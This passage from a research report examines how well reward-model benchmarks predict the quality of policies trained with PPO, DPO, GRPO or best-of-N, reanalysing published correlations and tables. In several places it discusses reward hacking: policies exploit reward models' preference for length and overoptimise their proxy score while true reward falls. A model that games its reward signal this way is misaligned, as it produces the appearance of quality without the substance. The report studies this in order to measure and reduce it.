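KL divergence measures the amount of optimisation well within one method but poorly across methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement or the same damage. Part of the reason is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward that still add to the KL divergence. Frick and colleagues note in support of their benchmark that sampling 32 answers gives about the same KL divergence as PPO, but this doesn't establish that the two apply a similar amount of optimisation.

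Gao and colleagues also compared the methods at equal reward-model scores. The curves then looked more alike, but PPO started with a larger gap between score and true reward and later reached a higher peak. Two reward models could therefore rank differently under the two methods even if somebody matched the amounts carefully. The penalty in PPO adds a further complication. In these experiments a stronger penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier, so two studies with the same number of updates and different penalties have applied different amounts of optimisation. (Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.)

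The gain from training depends partly on the starting policy. When Gao and colleagues replaced their policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, it gained less from the same reward model, though true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The effect of policy size was less regular in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which studies a variant of reinforcement learning that rewards variety in the policy's answers instead of penalising drift from the reference model. Starting policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, while one from the same family with 2.8 billion overoptimised severely at a similar KL divergence. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy shared a lineage.

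### Scoring reward models by their degree of overoptimisation

If one result at one value of N is arbitrary, a natural remedy is to use the whole curve. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, fit one curve $f$ to the true reward and another curve $g$ to the reward model's own score. They define the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one,

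$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $x$ is the distance $d$ and $k$ marks the end of the range tested. A reward model whose score rises exactly as much as the true reward has a $\gamma$ of 0, and higher values are worse.

They measured $\gamma$ for 14 publicly available reward models on 500 mathematics problems, using two policies that each wrote 1,024 answers per problem. They computed $\gamma$ in two ways, with either correctness or the strongest reward model's score as the true reward. Reward models with a low $\gamma$ tended to give better results in best-of-64 sampling and in PPO. For PPO, $r^2$ (the square of Pearson's coefficient) was above 0.7, which corresponds to a coefficient of at least 0.84 in size. The best-of-64 result on the same 500 problems is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is nearly one of the points on the curve they used to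 compute $\gamma$. The PPO results and those on a separate set of 390 exam problems are better tests.

Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model takes over 500,000 scorings, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that predicts it with fewer scorings. They tried 16 designs, all with correct and incorrect answers to the same problems. Six of them show the main pattern. The $r^2$ values are for one of the policies, with correctness as the true reward.

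| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | When the reward model scores | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by a human | 1, by a GPT-4 without RLHF | Correct one ranks first | 0.03 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, by a random model | Correct one ranks first | 0.82 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 restylings of one GPT-4o answer | Correct one ranks first | 0.21 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, by random models | Correct one ranks first | 0.92 |
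| 3, by random models | 3, by random models | All correct ones beat all incorrect ones | 0.94 |
| 3, by random models | 3, by random models | Share of the nine pairs in the right order | 0.89 |

RewardBench's mathematics part uses the design in the first row, which predicts almost nothing about downstream performance. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word-pieces) and GPT-4o's rewritten versions 407, while the incorrect answers tended to be wordy. A reward model could therefore pick out the correct answer by its length or style. Restyling one wrong answer three times helped little because the mistake stayed the same. Wrong answers from many models contain different mistakes, which is closer to what a reward model has to score in use.

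Kim and colleagues warn against taking $\gamma$ as the target. Across the 16 designs, those that predicted $\gamma$ better also predicted PPO results better up to a point, beyond which they predicted them worse. The best design for PPO had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with PPO results, while a design with an $r^2$ close to 0.9 with $\gamma$ had only 0.74 with PPO results, though with 14 reward models this difference could be due to chance. Their explanation is that ranking all the correct answers first suits best-of-N, which uses only the top answer, while PPO needs a steady signal. They add that $\gamma$ depends on the optimisation method and its settings, so a benchmark built to match it perfectly may be valid only for those settings.

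The warning also has a mathematical basis. If the scores from reward models A and B each rise linearly, as $a\,d$, the formula reduces to $\gamma = 2bk/(3a-2bk)$. Over the range up to N = 1,024, $\gamma$ is 0.95 for A and 0.44 for B, which correctly favours B for large N. If the range stops at N = 4, $\gamma$ is 0.19 for A and 0.11 for B, which still favours B even though A gives more true reward there. $\gamma$ measures how misleading a reward model's score is in proportion to the gain, but a developer who samples four answers wants the largest gain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also objects to any comparison of average rewards, because averages can miss disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which influence optimisation most. It compares the whole distribution of rewards instead.

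### The measure of the result

Human voters may reward style, tasks with checkable answers measure only correctness, and a language model grader's scores depend on its training and prompt. These measures can disagree even about policies trained with the same reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one starting policy three times with the same reward model, varying only the details of the training method.

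| Training details | Step reported | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | LiveCodeBench v5 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 50.81 | 64.58 |
| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 50.13 | 65.99 |
| Sequence-level loss and rescaled rewards | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 50.76 | 65.05 |

ArenaHard uses a language model to compare answers to difficult prompts, and style control adjusts for features such as length and formatting. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems and AIME contains competition mathematics problems, both with checkable answers. Each of the three policies comes first on at least one measure. The differences on the programming and mathematics tests are small and may be noise, but the second and third policies also swap ranks on ArenaHard when style control is applied. If this reward model were a data point in a correlation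 study, its outcome on ArenaHard without style control could be anywhere from 46.6 to 50.8.

An unreliable grader can also weaken a correlation. Kim and colleagues tested nine reward models on safety prompts, using GPT-4o-mini to decide whether each policy answer was a refusal. Their benchmark design had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the results but no significant $r^2$, which they attribute to the grader's unstable judgements.

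### When the grader shares the reward model's taste

Length is the best-documented example of a preference that reward models and final graders can share. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that users tend to prefer long answers to concise ones and that reward models learn this preference, which is why evaluations that control for length have become common. A policy then learns to write long answers because they earn higher reward, which *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) calls length hacking. If the final grader also favors long answers, the extra length looks like an improvement.

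For this to inflate the correlation between a benchmark and downstream performance, the benchmark's labels must favour length too. Suppose reward models differ in their skill $Q$ at recognising good answers and in their taste $L$ for long ones, and that the two are independent and vary equally. Each policy takes on both traits from its reward model. The benchmark score and the graded outcome are

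$$S = Q + sL \qquad\qquad Y = Q + tL$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the strength of the taste for length in the benchmark's labels and in the grader. If both are 1, the correlation between $S$ and $Y$ is a perfect 1.0, while the correlation between $S$ and real quality $Q$ is only 0.71. If the benchmark is free of the taste ($s=0$) and the grader has it ($t=1$), the correlation is 0.71 although the benchmark measures skill perfectly. A biased grader thus makes a biased benchmark look better than it is and an unbiased one look worse.

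The risk is greatest when the labels and the outcome come from the same source, as when one language model labels the benchmark's answers and later grades the policies, or when both rely on votes from the same website. Controls such as the one for length remove only the shared preferences that researchers have identified. In the study of DPO-type methods, adding a length correction to the training objective didn't fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

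The synthetic experiments have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones to imitate it. All of them came from the GPT-3 family, and the paper warns that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. If the small models share some of the large one's errors, a policy can exploit those errors and the measured true reward will still rise. Overoptimisation with real people could then begin earlier than in the measured curves. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama model for the true reward and Qwen models for the rest, and Kim and colleagues avoided most of it by checking answers for correctness.

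### Which checkpoint to report

Developers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training. Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint before collapse for each run, so the steps in their table range from 350 to 950. This is reasonable for someone who wants a good final model, but in a comparison of reward models it hides how much performance drops if training continues. For A and B, the best results for N up to 1,024 are 0.83 and 1.06, a gap of 0.23. At N = 1,024, the gap is 0.40 because A has declined from its best result and B hasn't.

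Choosing the best checkpoint also requires a measure of true reward during training, since the reward model's own score keeps rising while true reward collapses. A developer without one won't obtain the published result. If the developer uses the same noisy test to choose the checkpoint and to report its score, the score will be too high on average, and the bias will be larger for runs with more checkpoints.

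Frick and colleagues handle a similar problem in best-of-N sampling by recording, for each reward model, both the highest true score with up to 32 answers and the score at 32. The two are equal if there is no overoptimisation. Neither predicted their DPO results as well as accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues suggest that both may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation. A correlation study could likewise report one coefficient for the best checkpoint and another for a stopping point fixed in advance.

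## What the main correlation studies did and found

Five studies from 2024 and 2025 compare reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the policies those models helped produce. The studies differ in policy, optimisation method and outcome, but all five include RewardBench, so readers can compare how one benchmark performs under different conditions.

### Nine reward models on Chatbot Arena

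Frick and colleagues ran the only one of the five experiments in which people judged the trained policies. They used DPO to train nine policies, each on a different reward model's rankings, and each policy took part in about 2,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

In the table below, "votes" is the share of the benchmark's human votes that the reward model agrees with. "Correctness" is how often the reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. "Model ranking" is the Spearman correlation between its ranking of 20 language models and the human ranking.

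| Reward model | Votes (%) | Correctness (%) | Model ranking | Policy's rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 0.93 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 0.91 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 0.76 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 0.69 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 61 | 0.89 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
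| None (untrained policy) | – | – | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 0.88 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 0.95 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 0.76 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 0.86 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Pearson's correlation with the policies' ratings is 0.71 for the votes column, 0.60 for correctness and −0.05 for model ranking. Frick and colleagues report a headline figure of 0.77 for their benchmark. The gap may come from the choice of prompts, since the coefficient for votes is 0.79 on coding prompts alone and 0.57 on mathematics prompts. They conclude, as the table suggests, that accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings best, accuracy on correctness came next, and model ranking predicted almost nothing.

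Their explanation is that accuracy is calculated by comparing one pair of answers at a time, while a ranking of whole models averages over thousands of answers. This is plausible for DPO, which also works with individual pairs. Measures that average over smaller groups of answers had some predictive power, but less than accuracy. Among the correctness tests, mathematics was the most predictive subject. The area under the ROC curve also did well, even in subjects where the other measures failed. It is roughly the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, possibly from a different prompt, after each prompt's scores are rescaled to the same range.

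The correlation for accuracy rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its weakest prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any area during training. That explanation would fit PPO better than this experiment, in which the reward models only scored answers that the untrained policy had written.

RewardBench did worse than nothing, with a negative correlation between its ranking of the nine reward models and the ranking of their policies.

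### How firm the Chatbot Arena result is

Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored no higher than the untrained one. The confidence intervals of the top four policies overlap, as do those of the bottom four, so the votes mainly separate two groups, with ArmoRM's policy in between. The reward models' accuracy on votes doesn't separate these groups cleanly. The policy trained with OffsetBias was in the top group, even though OffsetBias agreed with fewer votes than three of the four reward models behind the bottom group. The differences between policies are also modest. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst on Chatbot Arena's rating scale, which means it would win about 56% of votes in a direct comparison.

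Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene reward models, which have the highest accuracy and trained the two best policies. Without them, the coefficient for votes falls from 0.71 to 0.28. (Four of the paper's nine authors also worked on the Athene-70B release, which the paper cites as the source of these reward models. Voters didn't know which policy had written which answer, so this can't have biased the ratings directly.)

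The human-vote part of the benchmark had an advantage beyond sharing its voters with the outcome, because its pairs and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts come from the same pool of 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. A developer whose users ask other kinds of questions, or have other tastes, may see a lower correlation. The correctness part has no such advantage and still has a coefficient of 0.60, so the shared source can't be the only reason the benchmark correlates with the outcome.

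Frick and colleagues also had many measures to choose from. They tried seven measures on seven categories of prompts with human votes, and five more on five subjects with checkable answers. All 74 resulting coefficients come from the same nine policies, and the best of them will usually look better than it would in a fresh experiment. Scoring by the weakest categories added another choice. The 0.77 is therefore better read as the result of a search for good measures than as a test of one measure fixed in advance. The relationship may still be real, and Frick and colleagues limit their claim to one policy trained with DPO.

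### Checks with best-of-N sampling

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, avoided training because they considered reinforcement learning too slow and unstable for the purpose. Their benchmark has 3,197 prompts from real users, covering 37 kinds of ordinary request and 12 kinds of harmful one. Fourteen language models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 rated the answers. Some items are pairs of answers, and others are lists, which a reward model passes only if it scores the best answer above all the others. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators about 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness.

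To check the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of five answers and measured the quality of the picks on three outside tests, ArenaHard, MixEval (questions with known answers) and AdvBench (prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers). Spearman correlations were positive across tests and policies. The lists usually predicted results better than the pairs, while RewardBench correlated poorly.

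This is evidence that the benchmark helps to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling, but it is only weak evidence about training. By the formula given earlier, best-of-5 has a KL divergence of only 0.81, so the policy has hardly changed and there has been little chance for overoptimisation. The list items also test almost the same thing as the outcome measures, which is picking the best answer from a small set. It isn't surprising that they predict the outcome better than pairs do, and this advantage may not carry over to PPO.

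The check covers only reward models that output a number, not judges. Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard lists eight of these, so each coefficient probably rests on eight points at most. They left out a condition in which the five answers came from five different large models, because the reward models tended to favour one of those models, which made the scores unreliable. They kept a version with five small models of similar ability. Developers who sample only from their own policy won't meet this problem, but those who filter answers from several models will, so the omitted condition would have been more informative for them than the small-model version.

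They also found that, among the top ten reward models and judges, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. An overall score that averages the two can therefore put a reward model near the top even if it is mediocre at the one a developer needs.

### Higher RewardBench scores, similar policies

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four reward models, in two sizes and on two datasets, and used each for both best-of-N sampling and PPO. One dataset was UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons in which a language model had graded each answer separately on several qualities, and the other was a larger mixture that included UltraFeedback. The policy was Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, and the outcome was its average score on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They ran PPO twice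 with each reward model, once with prompts from UltraFeedback alone and once with extra prompts on mathematics and code.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

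PPO raised the policy's average score above its starting value of 56.8 with every reward model. With UltraFeedback prompts, the resulting policies differed by at most 1.2 points, although the reward models' RewardBench scores differed by up to 19. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy, and the one with the lowest produced the second best. Best-of-16 results had a wider range, 4.2 points, but came from a smaller set of tests. The same reward model ranked first under best-of-16 and PPO, but the order of the others differed.

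The 1.2-point range probably reflects real differences between the reward models rather than noise, because the four policies come in the same order with both sets of prompts, and two unrelated orderings of four would match only one time in 24. In both columns, the two reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone beat the two trained on the mixture, whatever their size, and RewardBench scores don't reflect this.

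Which reward model is best also depends on the test used after training. The larger UltraFeedback model leads mostly because of GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, where its policy scored 58.0 and the others between 51.0 and 53.0. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat answers, the policy trained with the larger mixture model won 31.6% of comparisons and the others about 26%, so a correlation study that used a chat test as its outcome would have ranked a different reward model first.

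Ivison and colleagues also tried a newer starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. With the larger UltraFeedback reward model, PPO raised its average from 61.3 to 65.8 on UltraFeedback prompts but lowered it to 58.9 on the extra prompts. For the older policy, the same change of prompts had lowered the average by 0.4 points. The choice of prompts mattered far more here than the choice of reward model did in the table, and a benchmark that scores only reward models cannot predict that effect.

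Wang and colleagues, in the Nemotron-Cascade project of December 2025, found something similar with newer and much stronger reward models. They built four from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The RewardBench scores rose with size and were 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2, respectively. They then used each reward model's scores to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO.

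Training with the 72B reward model gave the best ArenaHard result with style control, and a score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems about 3 points higher than training with the 7B one. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by at most 1 point. But a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a higher ArenaHard score. Wang and colleagues suspect that small gains above 90 on RewardBench mean little because so little room is left, and that each reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking matters more. Their example is the 7B model, which rewarded length, so the policy learned to write longer answers and scored much higher on ArenaHard without style control than with it.

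They also say that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poor policies, which would support using the benchmark to discard weak candidates. They report no correlation coefficient for either claim. The comparison may also have favoured the largest model, because all four reward models used one training recipe without a KL penalty or rescaled rewards. Wang and colleagues found elsewhere in the same project that smaller reward models need these to keep training stable, while the 72B model does about as well without them.

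### Four policies, twelve points

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* because they suspected that earlier benchmarks let reward models succeed by recognising the style of a stronger language model. It has 1,327 prompts, and GPT-4o wrote both the correct and incorrect answers for most of them. Each answer comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard accuracy" counts only comparisons in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

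For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to an incorrect answer that replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer sentence with the same mistake. Such errors are common. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average on the benchmark, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

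Liu and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with results after training, using four reward models and the corresponding PPO policies released by Ivison and colleagues. Each reward model was trained on a different preference dataset. The policies' results covered mathematics, code and safety. For the benchmark scores, they used hard accuracy in mathematics and safety, and accuracy on pairs of answers with the same style in code. The Pearson correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. They call the correlation strong in the abstract but moderate in the analysis section.

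The p-values are consistent with a calculation on twelve points, from four policies in each of three areas. The points are not independent, because each reward model appears three times. Ivison and colleagues published results on the same tests for PPO policies trained with the same four sets of preference data. In eleven of the twelve cases, the policy scored between 0 and 3.4 points higher than before training. In the twelfth, the policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes lost 12.4 points on safety. If these are the same policies, as it seems, that one case accounts for most of the variation in the outcomes. The coefficient would then mainly reflect whether Liu and colleagues' benchmark gives a low safety score to one particular reward model, which is useful to know but much narrower than a general ability to predict how well policies turn out.

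The four policies may not be fully comparable either. Liu and colleagues say that each set of preference data had 60,000 examples and that PPO used the same training data throughout. Ivison and colleagues say that the Chatbot Arena set had only about 20,000 examples and that each policy trained on prompts from the same source as its reward model's data. If so, the prompts changed along with the reward model, and some of the differences between the policies may come from the prompts.

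Ivison and colleagues take the loss of safety as a sign that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, a policy can gain votes there by becoming less safe, and a benchmark that predicts those votes well would be a poor guide for a developer who cares about safety.

### Findings that hold across the studies

The most consistent finding is that RewardBench scores predict downstream results poorly. This holds for DPO, PPO, GRPO and best-of-N sampling, and for human votes as well as automatic tests. Three of the five papers introduced a rival benchmark, so they had an interest in showing that RewardBench predicts badly. Ivison and colleagues had no such interest, since five of the paper's nine authors had also helped write RewardBench, and they still found that using reward models with better scores barely improved results. The main reservation is that most of these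 comparisons involve reward models that were already good, and a benchmark may fail to rank good reward models correctly but still identify bad ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether reward models with low benchmark scores train poor policies. Wang and colleagues say they usually do, but in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, the reward model that trained the second-best policy scored 61.0 on RewardBench, so a cut-off at 70 would have excluded it.

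Reward-model size is no more reliable a guide to results after training. The largest reward model performed best in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But in the Chatbot Arena experiment, the largest of the nine, with 340 billion parameters, trained the lowest-rated policy, and InternLM2's 7B version clearly beat its 20B version.

Each new benchmark predicts results better than RewardBench in its own paper's experiment, but a good correlation in one experiment guarantees little about another, as the Chatbot Arena experiment shows. Five of the reward models in that experiment also appear in the published *RM-Bench* table of top scorers, and for those five the correlation between the *RM-Bench* score and the policy's rating is −0.61. Five of the experiment's models also appear on the *RMB* leaderboard, and for those the correlation is 0.42. Five models are too few to rank the benchmarks, and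 the *RM-Bench* scores lie within three points of each other.

In the comparison below, −0.35 comes from the four results with UltraFeedback prompts in the earlier table. The other coefficients are those reported in the studies.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Optimisation | Outcome | New benchmark's correlation | RewardBench's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | Votes on Chatbot Arena | Pearson 0.77, or 0.80 by weakest categories | Negative |
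| Zhou and colleagues | Probably up to 8 | Several | Best-of-5 | ArenaHard, MixEval, AdvBench | Spearman, positive | Poor |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | Tülu 2 13B | PPO | Mathematics, code and safety tests | Pearson 0.55 | Pearson 0.21 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 4 | Tülu 2 13B | PPO | Average over 11 tests | No new benchmark | Pearson −0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B | GRPO | ArenaHard, mathematics, code | No new benchmark | No coefficient; higher scores did not always help |

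## How the choice of reward models sets the correlation

The five studies above compare at most nine reward models each. Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 with 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling and 17 in PPO. They published the scores of all 17, so a reader can recalculate the PPO correlation with some reward models left out. The correlation ranges from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on which reward models are included.

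### The best-of-N result

If a benchmark takes its prompts from the same public tests that later measure the policies, the two sets of scores may correlate highly because they share questions. The design of RewardBench 2 rules this out. About 70% of its prompts are unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues made sure that no prompt overlapped with 20 widely used tests. RewardBench 2 is also harder than the first RewardBench, with leading reward models scoring 20 or more points lower.

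The best-of-N check used Tülu 3 8B SFT as its policy, an open model trained on example answers but not on preferences. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. Across the 113 reward models, the overall benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average test result. Scores in the factuality domain correlated best, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and programming well.

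Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies but rejected them for this experiment. With those policies, too many of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less, and results on the different tests no longer correlated even with each other. The weaker policy was a sensible choice, but it means the 0.87 comes from a setting where a reward model can help a lot.

The 0.87 is evidence only about best-of-N, but summaries of the work are less specific. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists the paper for 2026 as *RewardEval*, and the abstract there describes the benchmark as "highly correlated with downstream performance". Ai2 (2025), the institute where most of the authors work, wrote in its June newsletter that the new benchmark correlates more strongly than the old one with both RLHF and inference-time scaling, which includes best-of-N.

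### The 17 PPO runs

All the PPO runs also started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 over nine tests. A version of the same model trained with DPO scored 60.3. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model across various training settings.

In the table, "Tülu" data are the roughly 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled. "Skywork" data are 80,000 pairs that another team selected from existing data sets to build reward models that score very high on existing benchmarks.

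| No. | Built from | Training data | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tülu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 83.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 85.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tülu 3 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 81.6 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 78.8 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 78.5 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.9 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
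| 7 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 58.9 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.5 | 76.2 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 67.9 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 54.2 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 88.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
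| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 88.6 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.5 | 89.3 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 88.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 87.1 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The next table gives Pearson's correlation between each benchmark and the PPO column for different selections of reward models. Unless otherwise noted, these coefficients and the others below that involve these 17 reward models were calculated for this report from the published scores.

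| Reward models included | Number | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| All except 12 | 16 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| All except 10 to 12 | 14 | −0.72 | −0.81 |
| 1 to 12 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1 to 9 | 9 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

### Extreme points

Malik and colleagues deliberately made reward models 10 to 12 bad by training them on data with flipped preferences, in which the worse answer is labeled as better. Model 12 picks the right answer on RewardBench 2 only 6.1% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it has learned to score bad answers higher. PPO then trained the policy to write such answers, and the policy's score fell from 54.1 to 38.0.

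Reward model 12 is so far from both averages that it contributes 966 of the 1,118 in the sum of products behind Pearson's coefficient. A leave-one-out check reveals this influence by recalculating the coefficient with each reward model removed in turn. The coefficient is 0.21 without model 12 and between 0.71 and 0.77 when any other single model is removed.

Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, is −0.04 across all 17 reward models, so a study with these results could report a strong correlation or none.

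The correlation of 0.72 would also not have helped a developer pick the best reward model. Reward model 13 has the highest benchmark score but raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, while number 8 raised it by 6.6. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* measures this loss as regret, the percentage of the best available gain that a developer misses by choosing the top scorer. The regret here is 94%.

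Including bad reward models as a control is still reasonable, since it tests whether a very low score is a warning. It is a warning among the 12 reward models that match the policy in both lineage and training prompts, where the coefficient is 0.88 with or without number 12. But developers rarely have to choose between a working reward model and one with reversed labels like number 12, which almost any test set would expose.

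### A ceiling and a restricted range

Choosing among reward models 1 to 9 is closer to the decision a developer might face. All nine match the policy, and they differ in training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Their benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all score between 59.5 and 60.7.

The scores of the nine policies span only 1.2 points, which leaves a benchmark little to predict. Those differences may be mostly noise, because similar reward models produce gaps about as large. Policies trained with reward models 4 and 7, the near-identical pair mentioned earlier, differ by 0.8 points, and those trained with 13 and 14, which also share a recipe, differ by 1.3.

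Malik and colleagues describe the pattern as saturation, meaning that PPO with any decent reward model reaches about the level of the DPO model. Ivison and colleagues had also found this. Reporting the best checkpoint probably contributes to the saturation. Harder tests or a fixed stopping point might reveal differences between these reward models that the published averages don't show.

A second effect would lower the coefficient even without a ceiling. The standard deviation of the benchmark scores is 19.2 for numbers 1 to 12 and 5.9 for numbers 1 to 9. With a narrower range of benchmark scores, the same scatter in the outcomes hides more of the trend. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, a correlation of $r$ in the wide group becomes

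$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

in the narrow one, where $u$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. With $r = 0.88$ and $u = 0.31$, the result is about 0.5. So restricted range alone would cut the coefficient from 0.88 to about 0.5, and the further drop to −0.26 is what one would expect from a ceiling plus some noise, though nine reward models are too few to be sure.

The same formula applies to the Chatbot Arena experiment, whose nine reward models were all strong on RewardBench. The narrow range of their scores would have weakened any correlation with the results, but it couldn't have turned a positive relation into a negative one.

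### Two groups mixed together

Removing the three bad reward models reverses the correlation, to −0.72. The reversal comes from reward models 13 to 17, which don't match the policy. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tülu model. The other two started from the policy's own checkpoint but were trained only on Skywork data, so their training prompts differ from those that PPO used.

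On average, these five score 69.4 on RewardBench 2 and train policies that score 56.4. The averages for the nine matched reward models are 60.6 and 60.1. This gap between the groups accounts for 83% of the negative covariance behind the −0.72 correlation, so most of the effect comes from a difference in lineage and data that the benchmark doesn't measure. Someone who saw only the coefficient might wrongly conclude that better benchmark scores make reward models worse.

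A leave-one-out check would not reveal this problem, because the coefficient stays between −0.66 and −0.80 whichever of the 14 reward models is removed. Plotting the points and labeling each with its reward model's lineage would show the two groups.

The lineage effect itself has good support, because some of the reward models form matched comparisons:

- Number 2 has the same data, learning rate and number of passes as numbers 13 and 14, but started from the policy's checkpoint. It scores about 4 points lower on the benchmark, and its policy scores 4.6 to 5.9 points higher.
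- Numbers 4 and 7 have the same recipe as number 15, apart from the starting model. They score about 10 points lower on the benchmark, and their policies score 3.1 to 3.9 points higher.

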